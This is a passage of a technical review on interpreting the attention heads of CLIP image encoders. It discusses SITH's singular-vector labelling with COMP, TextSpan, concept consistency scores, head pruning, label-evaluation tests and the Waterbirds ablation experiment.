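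This misalignment would explain why words can preserve classification while losing much of the vector, since class scores don't depend on components perpendicular to the text embeddings. But it cannot explain the whole residual. Removing modality-specific entries left retrieval mostly intact, whereas short SpLiCE decompositions made it worse, so their residual must also contain information that images and captions share.

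The size of the misaligned part depends on the dictionary. Papadimitriou and colleagues, who did not use the extra training term, found that almost all of the weight went to entries active for only one modality, but many of these entries pointed in directions that barely distinguished images from texts. The encoder's cut-off can produce this effect, because an entry that scores slightly higher for images will often be above the cut-off for images and below it for texts. Adding the training term lowered the explained share for CLIP's ViT-B/32 only from 86% to 84%, so reconstruction gives little reason to prefer one dictionary over the other.

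**Curved structure.** If a property varies along a curve, straight directions can approximate it only piece by piece. Suppose embeddings lie on a circle and each is approximated with one dictionary entry. The worst-placed embedding keeps 85% of its squared length with eight evenly spaced entries, and 96% with 16. The larger dictionary fits better, but the circle still represents a single property. The golden retriever entries could have split for this reason, or because fur and muzzles really are separate concepts.

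ConSDL recovers artificial dictionaries almost perfectly, but its results agree less between runs on real models. Choi and colleagues suggest this may be because real models have curved structure, more concepts, and greater differences in how often those concepts occur. The outputs of the late attention heads seem to lie on curved surfaces, which independently supports curvature, but no experiment has measured how much of a text residual curvature causes.

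Misalignment and missing words are the best-supported explanations for what a word decomposition misses, and noise is unlikely to be the main cause. How much each contributes is unknown because the studies used different models, layers and dictionaries. To separate misalignment from missing words, one could first measure how much of the decomposition's residuals lies along the image-only entries of a learned dictionary. One could then add new phrases to the vocabulary and measure how much more of the rest they explain than an equal number of random vectors at the same sparsity.

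## Decomposing the head's weights instead of its outputs

TextSpan finds a head's directions from its outputs on a set of photographs, so a property that hardly varies among those photographs is unlikely to get a label. Gentile and colleagues avoid this by analysing the head's value-output matrix, which is the same for every image. Their method, SITH (Semantic Inspection of Transformer Heads), splits the matrix into 64 pairs of directions and describes each direction with a short list of concepts.

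### The directions a head reads and writes

The split is a singular value decomposition, the operation that Zhao and colleagues applied to a matrix of embeddings. For a head of ViT-L/14, with tokens written as rows, it has the form

$$W_{VO} = \sum_{j=1}^{64} \sigma_j\, u_j v_j^\top .$$

The vectors $u_j$ are the left singular vectors and the $v_j$ are the right ones. Within each set, the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular to one another. The singular values $\sigma_j$ are positive numbers in descending order. When a token $z$ enters the head, the matrix turns it into

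$$\sum_{j=1}^{64} \sigma_j\,\langle z, u_j\rangle\, v_j .$$

Each left singular vector is a direction the head reads from the token, and the right singular vector with the same index is the direction it writes in response. The singular value is the gain between the two.

Suppose a head has only two pairs. The first has $\sigma_1=2$, reads $(1,0,0)$ and writes $(0,1,0)$. The second has $\sigma_2=1$, reads $(0,1,0)$ and writes $(0,0,1)$. The head maps the token $(3,4,5)$ to $2\cdot3$ units of the first writing direction plus $1\cdot4$ units of the second, which gives $(0,6,4)$. The token's third coordinate has no effect, because neither pair reads it.

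The four late layers have 4,096 right singular vectors. With five concepts per vector, SITH produces about 20,000 labels, too many for a person to check. Gentile and colleagues therefore use GPT-5-mini to search the concept lists for vectors on a particular subject. For selected heads, they print the concept lists for the vectors with the five largest singular values.

### How COMP chooses concepts

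To compare a right vector with texts, SITH maps it into the shared space through the final layer normalisation and the matrix $P$. It then centres and rescales the vector and the ConceptNet entries as SpLiCE does. Coherent Orthogonal Matching Pursuit (COMP) approximates the centred vector by a weighted sum of $K$ concepts, with no negative weights.

Gentile and colleagues compare COMP with two simpler rules. Top-k takes the $K$ concepts with the highest cosine similarity to the vector. Nonnegative orthogonal matching pursuit is OMP without negative weights. In each round, it picks the concept whose dot product with the unexplained part of the vector is highest, then refits all weights.

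COMP follows the same steps as matching pursuit but scores each candidate $t$ by

$$\text{score}(t) = \langle r, t\rangle + \frac{\lambda}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\langle t, s\rangle ,$$

where $r$ is the unexplained part and $S$ is the set of concepts already chosen. The first term rewards a better reconstruction. The second, the coherence term, rewards similarity to the earlier picks. It is zero in the first round, so all three rules start with the same concept. With $\lambda=0$, COMP is ordinary matching pursuit. The published lists use $\lambda=0.3$ and $K=5$.

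For example, take the vector $(0.96, 0.28, 0)$ and three concepts: "red" at $(1,0,0)$, "scarlet" at $(0.96,0,0.28)$ and "apple" at $(0,1,0)$. Every rule picks "red" first, which leaves $(0,0.28,0)$ unexplained. The second round of COMP then gives these scores:

| Candidate | Reconstruction term | Coherence term, $\lambda=0.3$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| scarlet | 0 | 0.288 | 0.288 |
| apple | 0.28 | 0 | 0.280 |

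COMP picks "scarlet", while matching pursuit picks "apple". Together, "red" and "apple" reproduce the vector exactly. "Red" and "scarlet" reach a cosine similarity of 0.96, and the refit gives "scarlet" a weight of zero because it doesn't improve the fit. With $\lambda=0.2$, "scarlet" would have scored only 0.192, and COMP would also have picked "apple".

### Fit against coherence

For the last attention layer, Gentile and colleagues plotted the fidelity and coherence of lists with 5, 10, 20 and 50 concepts. They measured fidelity as the cosine similarity between a singular vector and its reconstruction. To measure coherence, they had GPT-5-mini rate each list from 1 (unrelated concepts) to 5 (a single clear meaning).

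Matching pursuit fitted the vectors best, but its lists often combined unrelated concepts, even when they had only five. Top-k gave coherent lists that fitted poorly, and going from five concepts to 50 helped little because the concepts nearest a vector tend to be redundant. COMP fell between the two on both fit and coherence. The methods ranked the same way in the three preceding layers and for the left vectors of the last layer.

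COMP's coherence scores are partly a product of the method, because COMP selects concepts that are similar to one another and the language model then rates their similarity. With $\lambda=0.3$, a candidate whose average cosine with the earlier picks is 0.8 gets a bonus of 0.24. This is more than the best of 1.35 million random directions would contribute through the reconstruction term, since its cosine with a fixed vector in 768 dimensions is only about 0.17. COMP can therefore give a vector that mixes two subjects a coherent list of concepts about only one of them.

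Running COMP on random directions would show how much coherence the rule produces by itself. The first concept would be arbitrary, but the coherence term would add related ones, so the ratings might still be high. Only the difference between these ratings and those for real singular vectors would be evidence about CLIP. Gentile and colleagues report no such comparison. The ratings for matching pursuit don't have this problem, and they were lower than COMP's.

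The printed weights also show traces of the coherence term. For a left vector of head 3 in layer 22, which the researchers summarise as "ceiling", "ceiling floor" has a weight of 0.177, while the plain word "ceiling", the clearest label on the list, has a weight of 0.014 and adds almost nothing to the fit. Some lists have only three or four concepts instead of five, probably because the refit set the other weights to zero. In matching pursuit, this can happen when a later concept makes an earlier one redundant, but in COMP a new pick can have zero weight from the start, as "scarlet" does in the example.

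Fine-tuning provides better evidence, because the correct subject is known in advance. Gentile and colleagues fine-tuned the value and output matrices of the late layers on datasets of flowers, pets and birds, then applied SITH to the change in the weights. Most of the resulting vectors had concept lists that fit the training subject, with entries such as "alpine flowers", "english bulldog" and "chiffchaff". The coherence term cannot explain this match, since it only makes the concepts agree with one another. However, the criterion was generous, because a list counted as fitting if one of its five concepts was suitable, and for the flower dataset anything to do with nature was accepted. Applying the same criterion to the original model's vectors would give the baseline.

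The labels also fit images to some degree. GPT-5-mini rated how well each vector's label matched its closest images on a scale from 0 to 2, and agreement was consistently high, especially in the last layer. These instructions were also lenient, accepting symbolic and metaphorical links and telling the model to be imaginative. In addition, the search compared the vector with the whole class token at that layer, which contains everything earlier parts of the model have written. A match between "pink red" and red images is therefore evidence about what the direction means, but the head itself may have written little in that direction for those images.

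### Why the fit stays incomplete

None of the three rules reconstructs all vectors, even with 50 concepts. Each rule's average fidelity over the last four layers stays below 0.7. A reconstruction with a cosine of 0.7 to the original vector captures 49% of its squared length, so Gentile and colleagues' claim that COMP's reconstructions closely match the originals is too strong for a typical vector.

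They suggest, citing Bhalla and colleagues, that some vectors contain non-semantic or task-irrelevant information that no concept can describe. The evidence on whole embeddings makes noise an unlikely main cause of a poor fit. For singular vectors, a poor fit also has a technical explanation unrelated to the texts.

Fidelity compares vectors in the 1,024-dimensional residual stream, but the concepts lie in the 768-dimensional shared space, so SITH has to map each reconstruction back. It adds the average image embedding, rescales, and multiplies by the pseudo-inverse of $P$, which gives the shortest vector that $P$ maps to the resulting point. But $P$ erases at least 256 dimensions, and the pseudo-inverse can't restore them. A random direction has a quarter of its squared length in 256 of the 1,024 dimensions, so its fidelity could not exceed 0.87 even with a perfect set of concepts.

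SITH also applies layer normalisation before $P$ but does not undo it on the way back, because attempts to do so gave worse results. One could measure the combined loss by sending each singular vector to the shared space and back without replacing it by concepts. The cosine between the original and returned vectors would be the highest score any concept list could reasonably reach, so the reported fidelity should be compared with it.

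Fidelity rises towards the last layer. Gentile and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may encode simpler features for which ConceptNet has few words, and that their vectors may be less well aligned with the final projection. The second reason does not apply to a head's direct effect, because whatever a head in layer 20 adds to the residual stream stays in the sum, and $P$ maps it in the same way as a vector from layer 23. But a head in layer 20 can also write information for later layers in the dimensions that $P$ erases, and a reconstruction from concepts would miss this part. Those dimensions are less useful to the last attention layer, because only one MLP block follows it.

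### Replacing the last attention layer

To test whether the concepts preserve the model's behaviour, Gentile and colleagues replaced the singular vectors of layer 23 with their reconstructions and measured zero-shot accuracy on four datasets, including ImageNet, Flowers102 and Oxford Pets. They compared the results with the accuracy of the original model and with the accuracy when all heads of the layer were set to zero. The replacement reduced accuracy only negligibly.

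The floor determines how much this result means. A natural score is the share of the layer's effect that survives,

$$\frac{A_{\text{text}} - A_{\text{zero}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{zero}}} ,$$

where $A$ stands for accuracy. Suppose the original model reaches 75% and the replacement 74%. If zeroing the layer lowers accuracy to 50%, the concepts preserve 96% of its effect. If it lowers accuracy only to 73%, they preserve half. The same loss of one point would then be a poor result.

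Zero-ablation is also a rather low baseline, because it removes each head's average output, which one could restore without any texts. Mean-ablation would be a fairer comparison.

SITH's test replaces only one layer, so it is easier than the test Gandelsman and colleagues ran on all four late layers, where all information about an image had to pass through the texts. The other three late layers remain intact in SITH's test, and they carry some of the same kinds of information. For example, TextSpan's labels for head 9 of layer 21 and head 11 of layer 22 are mostly colours, so these heads would still supply colour information to the embedding if the reconstruction damaged the colour head in layer 23.

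The focus on right vectors also suggests that the replacement leaves the left vectors and singular values unchanged. If so, each head still computes the same 64 quantities from the image, and the concepts determine only the direction in which each quantity is added to the embedding.

A harder test would replace all four late layers together, since Gentile and colleagues already have the concept lists for them. It would also help to swap the lists among a head's vectors. If accuracy hardly fell, the test would provide little support for the individual labels.

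### What the weights leave open

The weights determine what a head can write, but attention and the input determine what it does write. If $\bar z = \sum_i \alpha_i z_i$ is the average token after weighting by attention, the head contribution is

$$\sum_{j=1}^{64} \sigma_j\,\langle \bar z, u_j\rangle\, P v_j ,$$

leaving aside constants and the scale of layer normalisation. The dot product $\langle \bar z, u_j\rangle$ depends on the image. A head may have a large singular value for a direction that real images almost never activate. Gentile and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that the effective contribution of a direction depends on the tokens and the attention scores.

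If $C$ is the covariance matrix of $\bar z$ over a set of images, the covariance of the head's output in the residual stream is

$$V\Sigma\,(U^\top C\,U)\,\Sigma V^\top ,$$

where $U$ and $V$ have the singular vectors as columns and $\Sigma$ is the diagonal matrix of singular values. If the inputs varied equally in every direction, the right singular vectors would be the principal components of the output, in the same order. Real inputs do not vary equally. With singular values of 2 and 1 and input variances of 0.1 and 1 along the two left vectors, the output variances are $4\cdot0.1=0.4$ and 1, so the second vector is the more important one in practice. If the inputs along the two left vectors are also correlated, the principal components no longer coincide with the singular vectors at all.

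SITH and TextSpan therefore provide different information. SITH can find a direction for medical scans that ImageNet would never reveal. TextSpan can show that a head's output varies mostly along five of its 64 directions on a given dataset. A simple way to combine them would be to keep SITH's vectors and rank them by how much the head's output varies along each one on the images of interest.

SITH also uses some data, because the average image embedding that it subtracts comes from the web images in CC12M. Subtracting the average makes sense for image embeddings, which all contain it, but a singular vector may not. Suppose a mapped singular vector has length 1 and is at right angles to the average, and the average has a squared length of 0.47, the mean similarity between images that Liang and colleagues measured in CLIP. Then $0.47/1.47$, or 32%, of the target's squared length comes from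 the average embedding and not from the head. The layer normalisation shift $\beta$, which SITH adds to every vector before mapping it, may offset some of this.

The sign of each pair is also arbitrary, because reversing both $u_j$ and $v_j$ leaves their product unchanged. When a token has a negative dot product with $u_j$, the head writes in the direction of $-v_j$. The list for $v_j$ doesn't cover this case, since COMP allows no negative weights. For the leading vector of head 8 in layer 23, the concepts include "pink red" and "scarlet reds", but they don't show what the head adds when the dot product is negative. Running COMP on $-v_j$ as well would supply the missing concepts.

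The labels for paired left and right vectors sometimes seem to conflict. In the same colour head, one pair reads "orange" and writes "purple", and another reads "yellow" and writes "blue". In a head for people, the leading pair reads "women" and writes "men". Gentile and colleagues describe such pairs as strongly aligned in meaning, and the labels in each pair do share a theme. Taken literally, however, they imply that an orange patch would push the image embedding towards purple. The other 63 pairs may correct this, or the labels for the left vectors may be unreliable, since SITH maps them through a projection meant for the model's final output. Passing orange and yellow patches through the head and comparing its whole output with colour words would show whether the head actually pushes the embedding towards the wrong colour.

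### Agreement with TextSpan and the choice of units

For several heads, SITH and TextSpan arrive at similar subjects:

| Head | TextSpan | SITH |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 20, head 4 | Image with a pair of subjects; Image with five subjects | two girls; two combatants; comedy duos |
| Layer 21, head 11 | Photo captured in the Arizona desert; Picture taken in Cyprus | ocean beach; sandiego; southern california |
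| Layer 22, head 2 | Urban park greenery; Cozy home interior | outdoor concert; conference center; store interior |

This agreement, like the one on clothing and tables for head 3 in layer 22, is better evidence than a good fit, because the two methods used different text pools and only TextSpan analysed the head's outputs. The table also illustrates SITH's finer detail. TextSpan's list for head 4 of layer 20 mentions groups of several sizes, whereas SITH's leading vector concerns pairs. Gentile and colleagues report that many heads match, but they show only selected heads and give no agreement score for all 64.

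Agreement about a head's subject does not imply that the individual singular vectors are the units in which the model works. If all singular values differ, the algebra fixes the vectors up to sign. Equal singular values leave the choice arbitrary, as equal variances do for principal components, and nearly equal values cause almost as much trouble. The matrix

$$\begin{pmatrix}1.01 & 0\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}$$

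has singular vectors along the two axes. Adding 0.01 to both off-diagonal entries rotates them by 32°, although the matrix as a whole has changed by only about 1%. Two concepts with separate lists before such a change could appear mixed afterwards.

In practice, the vectors appear fairly stable. Gentile and colleagues found that the right singular vectors hardly changed after fine-tuning on flowers, pets or birds. Their measure gives more weight to vectors with large singular values, so it is less informative about the many vectors with small ones, where close values are more likely to matter.

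Even perfectly stable singular vectors could misrepresent the head, because they have to be perpendicular. Suppose a head detects snow and forest through two perpendicular reading directions and writes a unit vector for each. If the two written vectors have a cosine of 0.8, the decomposition's first right vector is their normalised sum, with a singular value of $\sqrt{1.8}\approx1.34$, and its second is their normalised difference, with $\sqrt{0.2}\approx0.45$. COMP would label the first as something like "snowy forest". The second means "snow but not forest", which a list without negative weights cannot express.

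To test whether the singular vectors are special, one could rotate them at random within the head's output space and label the rotated directions with matching pursuit, which has no coherence term. If the resulting lists were as coherent and fitted as well as those for the singular vectors, there would be no reason to treat the singular vectors as the head's own units.

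## Whether the texts chosen for a head share one theme

TextSpan returns a list of texts, and someone then has to turn that list into a role such as "Colors". For head 1 of layer 22 in OpenCLIP's ViT-L/14 this is easy, but for head 3 of layer 20 it is not:

| Rank | Layer 22, head 1 ("Shapes") | Layer 20, head 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A semicircular arch | Intrica wood carvingte |
| 2 | An isosceles triangle | Image snapped in Spain |
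| 3 | An oval | Photo taken in Bora Bora, French Polynesia |
| 4 | Rectangular object | An image of a Preschool Teacher |
| 5 | A sphere | A breeze |

(The garbled entry is presumably "Intricate wood carving".)

Gandelsman and colleagues suggest three explanations for lists like the second: the head has no coherent property, the pool has a gap, or several heads share a role. These explanations predict different results. If the pool has a gap, a better pool should produce a theme. If heads share a role, running TextSpan on the sum of their contributions should produce one. Gandelsman and colleagues report neither test.

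A fourth possibility is that the head has several coherent roles. TextSpan removes each direction after labelling it, so a head with separate directions for carvings, places and professions would get a mixed list even if every label were accurate.

### Labels from a language model

*Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* used ChatGPT to label heads in six CLIP models, giving it five hand-labelled heads as examples. The paper's entanglement score measures how often heads share a label, and is 0 if every head has its own. Its association score is the share of heads whose label fits at least three of their texts, as judged by hand.

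Three of the four researchers later replaced the manual judgment with language models. Madasu, Lal and Howard (2025), in *Pruning the Paradox*, define the concept consistency score of a head as the number of its top five texts $T_i$ that fit its label $C_h$:

$$\text{CCS}(h) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} \mathbb 1[\,T_i \text{ fits } C_h\,].$$

A text counts toward the score only if GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet all agree that it fits. A score of 5 is high, 3 is moderate, and 0 or 1 is low. The table combines the results of both papers, and its last two columns are sums from the published score distributions. DataComp, like LAION, is a collection of web images used for training.

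| Model | Entanglement | At least 3 texts fit (by hand) | At least 3 texts fit (language models) | All 5 fit (language models) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI | 0.437 | 44% | 75% | 17% |
| ViT-B/32, DataComp | 0.520 | 15% | 63% | 23% |
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 0.500 | 35% | 79% | 21% |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | 0.541 | 17% | 77% | 27% |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 0.359 | 45% | 66% | 25% |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 0.343 | 56% | 84% | 33% |

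The two large models have the lowest entanglement scores. The earlier paper's text describes OpenAI's large model as more entangled than its smaller ones, but the figures show the opposite. However, the score depends on how finely ChatGPT divides its labels. Splitting "Locations" into "Cities" and "Landscapes" would lower the score without any change in the model. The score also counts duplicate heads as entangled, such as two that both respond only to colour.

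The second of the two middle columns is higher for every model, although both give the share of heads with at least three fitting texts and requiring three judges to agree should, if anything, lower the figure. The ranking also changes. OpenAI's ViT-L/14 comes second when judged by hand but second to last when judged by language models. ChatGPT may have assigned different labels the second time, in which case the results depend heavily on the labelling. The claim that larger models have more consistent heads holds in both columns for the LAION models, but in only one for OpenAI's.

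One of the researchers checked the language-model judges by rating 100 texts from three models. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, was between 0.81 and 0.83 for the researcher and the judges. This suggests that the judges apply a given label much as this person would, but the check did not cover whether the label was a good one.

### Vague labels with full marks

Some heads get the top score because their labels are so broad that almost any text fits. The table pairs labels and scores from Madasu and colleagues with the texts that Gandelsman and colleagues published for the same heads of the LAION ViT-L/14. The judges may have seen slightly different texts from those in the table. For one head printed in both papers, four of the five texts match.

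| Head | Label | Score | Texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 22, head 5 | Visual | 5 | Harmonious color scheme; An image of cheeks; Vibrant vitality; Captivating scenes; Dramatic chiaroscuro photography |
| Layer 23, head 9 | Descriptive | 5 | A clover; Futuristic space exploration; Image with a seagull (and two others) |
| Layer 23, head 1 | Diverse | 0 or 1 | Intense athlete; Antique historical artifact; Photograph taken in a retro diner (and two others) |

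None of these lists has an obvious theme. Two heads get the highest score, apparently because ChatGPT called them "Visual" and "Descriptive", and one gets a very low score, apparently because ChatGPT called it "Diverse". The "Counting" head gets less than the highest score, although its texts all concern numbers or groups of people.

The same pattern appears in the other models. Across all six models, 79 heads have full marks, and 13 of these have the label "Visual", "Descriptive" or "Descriptions". Of the 36 low-scoring heads, 17 have the label "Diverse", "Varied" or a variant of these. A low score may therefore mean that ChatGPT correctly labelled a mixed list as mixed.

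Even when a label is specific, its score should be compared with what chance would produce. If a quarter of the pool's sentences named places, a random list of five would contain exactly three places about 9% of the time, so five or six of ViT-L/14's 64 late heads would score 3 by chance. The LAION model has six heads labeled "Locations" with a score of 3, so these scores could be due to chance. Chance would not explain its four "Locations" heads with a score of 5, since random lists would produce only about 0.06 such heads on average.

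The score also doesn't account for how much variance each text explains. For example, a head with five colour texts that together explain 20% of its variance would score 5, while a head with four colour texts that explain 45% and an unrelated text that explains 1% would score 4, even though colour describes more of the second head's output. Adding up the variance explained by the texts that fit the theme would correct this. This matters because five texts leave at least half of a typical late head's variance unexplained.

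Ma, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *DeAR*, measured consistency without asking a language model to judge. They ran TextSpan on ViT-B/16, converted the texts to vectors with a separate sentence encoder, and let a clustering algorithm sort them into 12 groups. They kept five of these as core attributes: colour, shape, texture, object and location. Each text of a head goes to the nearest group, and if $p_j$ is the share in group $j$, the head's concept entropy is

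$$H = -\sum_j p_j \log_2 p_j .$$

If all five texts fall in one group, the entropy is 0. If three are about colour, one is about shape and one is about an object, the entropy is 1.37. Heads with low entropy count as specialised, those with high entropy as general, and the rest as mixed.

This method rules out labels like "Visual", but it must assign every text to a group. The paper's notation doesn't make clear whether a text can be assigned to any of the 12 groups or only to the chosen five. With only five, every text in a list of animals might be assigned to "object", and the head would appear to represent objects in general.

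Ma and colleagues used the roles to decide which heads to shield from newly trained tokens when they adapted CLIP to a task. Over 11 datasets, the harmonic mean of accuracy on trained and new classes was 82.7%, compared with 80.7% when they shielded all late heads and 80.9% when they shielded none. These results support treating heads differently. To show that the entropy picks the right heads, the method would also have to outperform a random assignment of the same number of heads to each role.

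### Pruning heads by their score

If consistent heads matter more to the model, removing them should do more damage. Madasu and colleagues tested this by zeroing the attention weights of all high-scoring heads, and separately those of all low-scoring heads. Zeroing the weights removes a head's average output and its influence on later layers as well as its image-specific contribution, so it is more drastic than mean-ablating the head's direct effect.

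The table shows the loss of zero-shot accuracy for four of the six models. ImageNet-A is a set of photographs chosen because they are hard to classify.

| Model | High-scoring heads pruned | Low-scoring heads pruned | Loss on Food101 (high / low) | Loss on ImageNet-A (high / low) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/16, OpenAI | 10 | 4 | 12.4 / 1.4 points | 24.4 / 2.6 points |
| ViT-B/16, LAION | 13 | 6 | 19.1 / 5.2 points | 12.7 / 10.5 points |
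| ViT-L/14, OpenAI | 16 | 11 | 2.3 / 0.3 points | 2.3 / 1.2 points |
| ViT-L/14, LAION | 21 | 3 | 4.6 / 0.7 points | 11.4 / 0.9 points |

Pruning the high-scoring heads did more damage in every row of the table, but it also removed more heads. In the LAION ViT-L/14, pruning either group lowered Food101 accuracy by about 0.22 points per head. In the LAION ViT-B/16, pruning the low-scoring heads lowered ImageNet-A accuracy more per head (1.8 points compared with 1.0). On CIFAR-10, it even lowered that model's accuracy more in total, by 7.4 points for six heads compared with 3.9 points for 13 high-scoring heads. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fits the claim much better, since pruning its high-scoring heads lowered accuracy several times as much per head on both datasets in the table.

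Madasu and colleagues also pruned equal numbers of heads drawn at random from those without full marks, averaging the results over five draws. Pruning the high-scoring heads again did more damage. This is the stronger comparison, but the two groups probably differed in depth. In the four smaller models, 20 of the 42 high-scoring heads are in the last layer, while random draws from the remaining heads would take at most about 19% from that layer on average. Since the last layers have the largest direct effect on the embedding, some of the damage may come from where the heads are. Basile and colleagues avoided this problem in their tests of LLaVA by matching the number of random heads in each layer to the number of selected heads.

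The researchers also tested for social bias by measuring how unevenly the portraits that best matched neutral prompts, such as "A photo of biologist", represented races and genders. Pruning the high-scoring heads usually reduced the imbalance. For race, the measure fell from 64.6 to 55.6 in OpenAI's ViT-B/16 but rose slightly in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, from 59.3 to 59.8. The researchers conclude that consistent heads drive the bias, but they don't report results from pruning random or low-scoring heads. Pruning any set of important heads might make the rankings less accurate and also less skewed.

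### Splitting heads into neuron–head pairs

Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, argue that heads are the wrong unit to label, because a model has few heads and many concepts, so each head has to encode several. They studied CLIP models whose image encoder is a ResNet, a convolutional network, with a single attention layer at the end. They split each head's output by the neurons that feed into it. The contribution of neuron $n$ through head $h$ is

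$$r^{n,h}(I) = \Big(\sum_i a_i^h(I)\, z_i^n(I)\Big)\, w^{n,h},$$

where $a_i^h$ is the head's attention weight on image position $i$, $z_i^n$ is the neuron's activation there, and $w^{n,h}$ is a fixed row of the head's value-output matrix.

They then replaced the contributions of all pairs, or of all neurons, with approximations that use only a few directions each, and measured accuracy on ImageNet.

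| Approximation | RN50x16 | RN50x64 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron–head pair | 70.7% | 73.9% |
| One direction per neuron | 66.9% | 71.0% |
| Three directions per neuron | 69.7% | 73.3% |

The perfect result for pairs follows from the formula. The bracket is a single number and $w^{n,h}$ never changes, so a pair can only write along one line. The result for neurons is more informative because a neuron in RN50x16 acts through 48 heads and could write in up to 48 directions, yet one direction preserves most of the accuracy. Bu and Gandelsman give no corresponding figure for whole heads, so their argument against heads relies on the small number of heads and on examples.

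A single direction also need not represent a single concept. The images with the largest contributions from one pair mostly show butterflies on clothing, while the images for its neuron show butterflies in general. But none of the 64 words chosen for the pair refers to clothing, and its direction is much closer to "butterfly" than to "butterfly clothing". Another pair's top images show people, and its leading words are "cnn", "cto" and "varsity", the last two with negative weights. Bu and Gandelsman acknowledge that many pairs still respond to unrelated things.

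Some pairs do track what their texts describe. For photographs of cars, the researchers selected the five pairs closest to "yellow" and measured how much of the image embedding came from them. The correlation between this amount and whether the car was yellow averaged 0.85 across model years, and the equivalent figure for "convertible" was 0.71. This is better evidence for a label than finding texts that share a theme, because it compares the pairs' output with a known property of each image.

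### Sanity checks for labels

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) examines which measures can detect a wrong label. It treats a label as a prediction of which inputs activate a unit. Recall is the share of activating images that fit the label, and precision is the share of fitting images that activate the unit. Intersection over union (IoU) is the number of images that both fit the label and activate the unit, divided by the number that do at least one.

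| Label | Recall | Precision | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Recall cannot distinguish "pet" from "animal", and precision cannot distinguish "pet" from "dog". Only IoU identifies the correct label.

Oikarinen and colleagues derived two tests from this example. The Missing Labels Test unmarks a random half of the images marked as fitting a correct label, making the label too specific. The Extra Labels Test marks random additional images until the number has doubled, making the label too general. A reliable measure's score should fall in both tests. They tried 18 measures on vision and language models, and only five passed: correlation, cosine similarity, IoU, the F1 score (which combines precision and recall), and the area under the precision–recall curve. Recall did not fall noticeably for any unit in the Extra Labels Test.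 Correlation fell for more than 99% of units in both tests and was also the best at ranking correct labels above wrong ones for units with known functions.

These tests require a unit with one number per image, so the study excludes attention heads. A neuron–head pair already meets this requirement. For a head, taking the dot product of its contribution with a text embedding or a principal component would give one number per image.

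The visual checks by Gandelsman and colleagues in effect test recall, because they look only at the images with the highest dot products and judge whether the text fits them. If a head labelled "An isosceles triangle" responded only to triangular road signs, for instance, these checks would miss it, since every retrieved image would still show a triangle.

The concept consistency score has the same weakness, with texts in place of images. It counts how many of a head's five texts fit the label, so replacing "Colors" with the broader "Visual" can never lower the score if the judges are consistent. The score therefore fails the Extra Labels Test by construction, which explains why vague labels get the maximum score. Subtracting the score that random texts from the pool would get with the same label would remove most of the advantage of vague labels.

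A better test of a "Colors" label would take a random sample of images with known colours and measure how well a colour property, such as redness, correlates with the head's output along a chosen direction. That property should correlate more strongly than either a narrower one, such as red clothing, or a broader one, such as vividness in general. Since a head can write in about 64 directions, the label would have to pass this test on several of them before it could describe the whole head.

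## Removing labelled heads to test their roles

Replacing a head's output with a text projection cannot confirm its label, because other texts with the same span would give the same result. Removing the head is a stricter test, because the label implies which of the model's abilities should change. Removing a head that supplies information about places should make the model rely less on the place in a photograph, while it recognises objects about as well as before. The pruning experiments of Madasu and colleagues did not test this, because they grouped heads by how consistent their texts were, not by subject.

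### The Waterbirds experiment

Gandelsman and colleagues ran such a test on Waterbirds, the dataset of birds in front of water or land. CLIP tends to mistake landbirds in front of water for waterbirds, and waterbirds in front of land for landbirds. The background is a spurious cue, meaning it often matches the type of bird but does not determine it.

Two kinds of bird and two backgrounds make four groups. The main measure is worst-group accuracy, the model's lowest accuracy on any group, because good results on the easy groups can hide a failure on a hard one.

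The researchers read TextSpan's descriptions of each head and assigned the head a role by hand. They then mean-ablated the direct contributions of all heads with the role "geolocation" or "image-location" and classified the birds zero-shot. As a control, they ablated ten random heads, repeated this five times and reported the best result.

| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
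| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best of five draws | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

Removing the location heads gave the best result in all three models. In ViT-L/14 it gained 25 points, but removing the best random draw of heads gained 10, so the 25 points overstate what the labels contributed.

The paper does not give the number of location heads or the layers the random heads came from, so it is unclear how demanding this control was. Ten location heads is plausible, since ChatGPT labelled at least ten late heads of the same model "Locations" for Madasu and colleagues. If the random heads came from all 24 layers of ViT-L/14, a draw of ten would include fewer than two heads from the last four layers on average, making the control too weak. If they came only from the last four layers, some draws probably included location heads, making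 the control too strong.

### Accuracy by bird and background

The four groups' results are more informative than worst-group accuracy alone. Each cell shows accuracy before and after removing the location heads.

| Group | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 86.1 → 80.5 | 93.1 → 92.1 | 69.8 → 62.3 |
| Waterbird on land | 63.5 → 81.6 | 66.2 → 77.8 | 37.2 → 43.3 |
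| Landbird on water | 45.6 → 57.5 | 47.7 → 72.9 | 71.0 → 87.9 |
| Landbird on land | 96.1 → 94.3 | 94.8 → 94.9 | 96.4 → 98.0 |

In every model, accuracy rose in both groups where the background conflicts with the bird, and it mostly fell or stayed about the same where they match. We would expect this if the models had lost information about the background.

The pattern also rules out a simpler explanation. With two classes, the prediction depends only on the sign of the margin

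$$m(I) = \langle M_{\text{image}}(I),\; t_{\text{waterbird}} - t_{\text{landbird}}\rangle ,$$

where the two $t$ vectors are the class texts. An ablation that changed $m$ by the same amount for every image would favour one kind of bird at the expense of the other. It could not raise accuracy for both waterbirds on land and landbirds on water.

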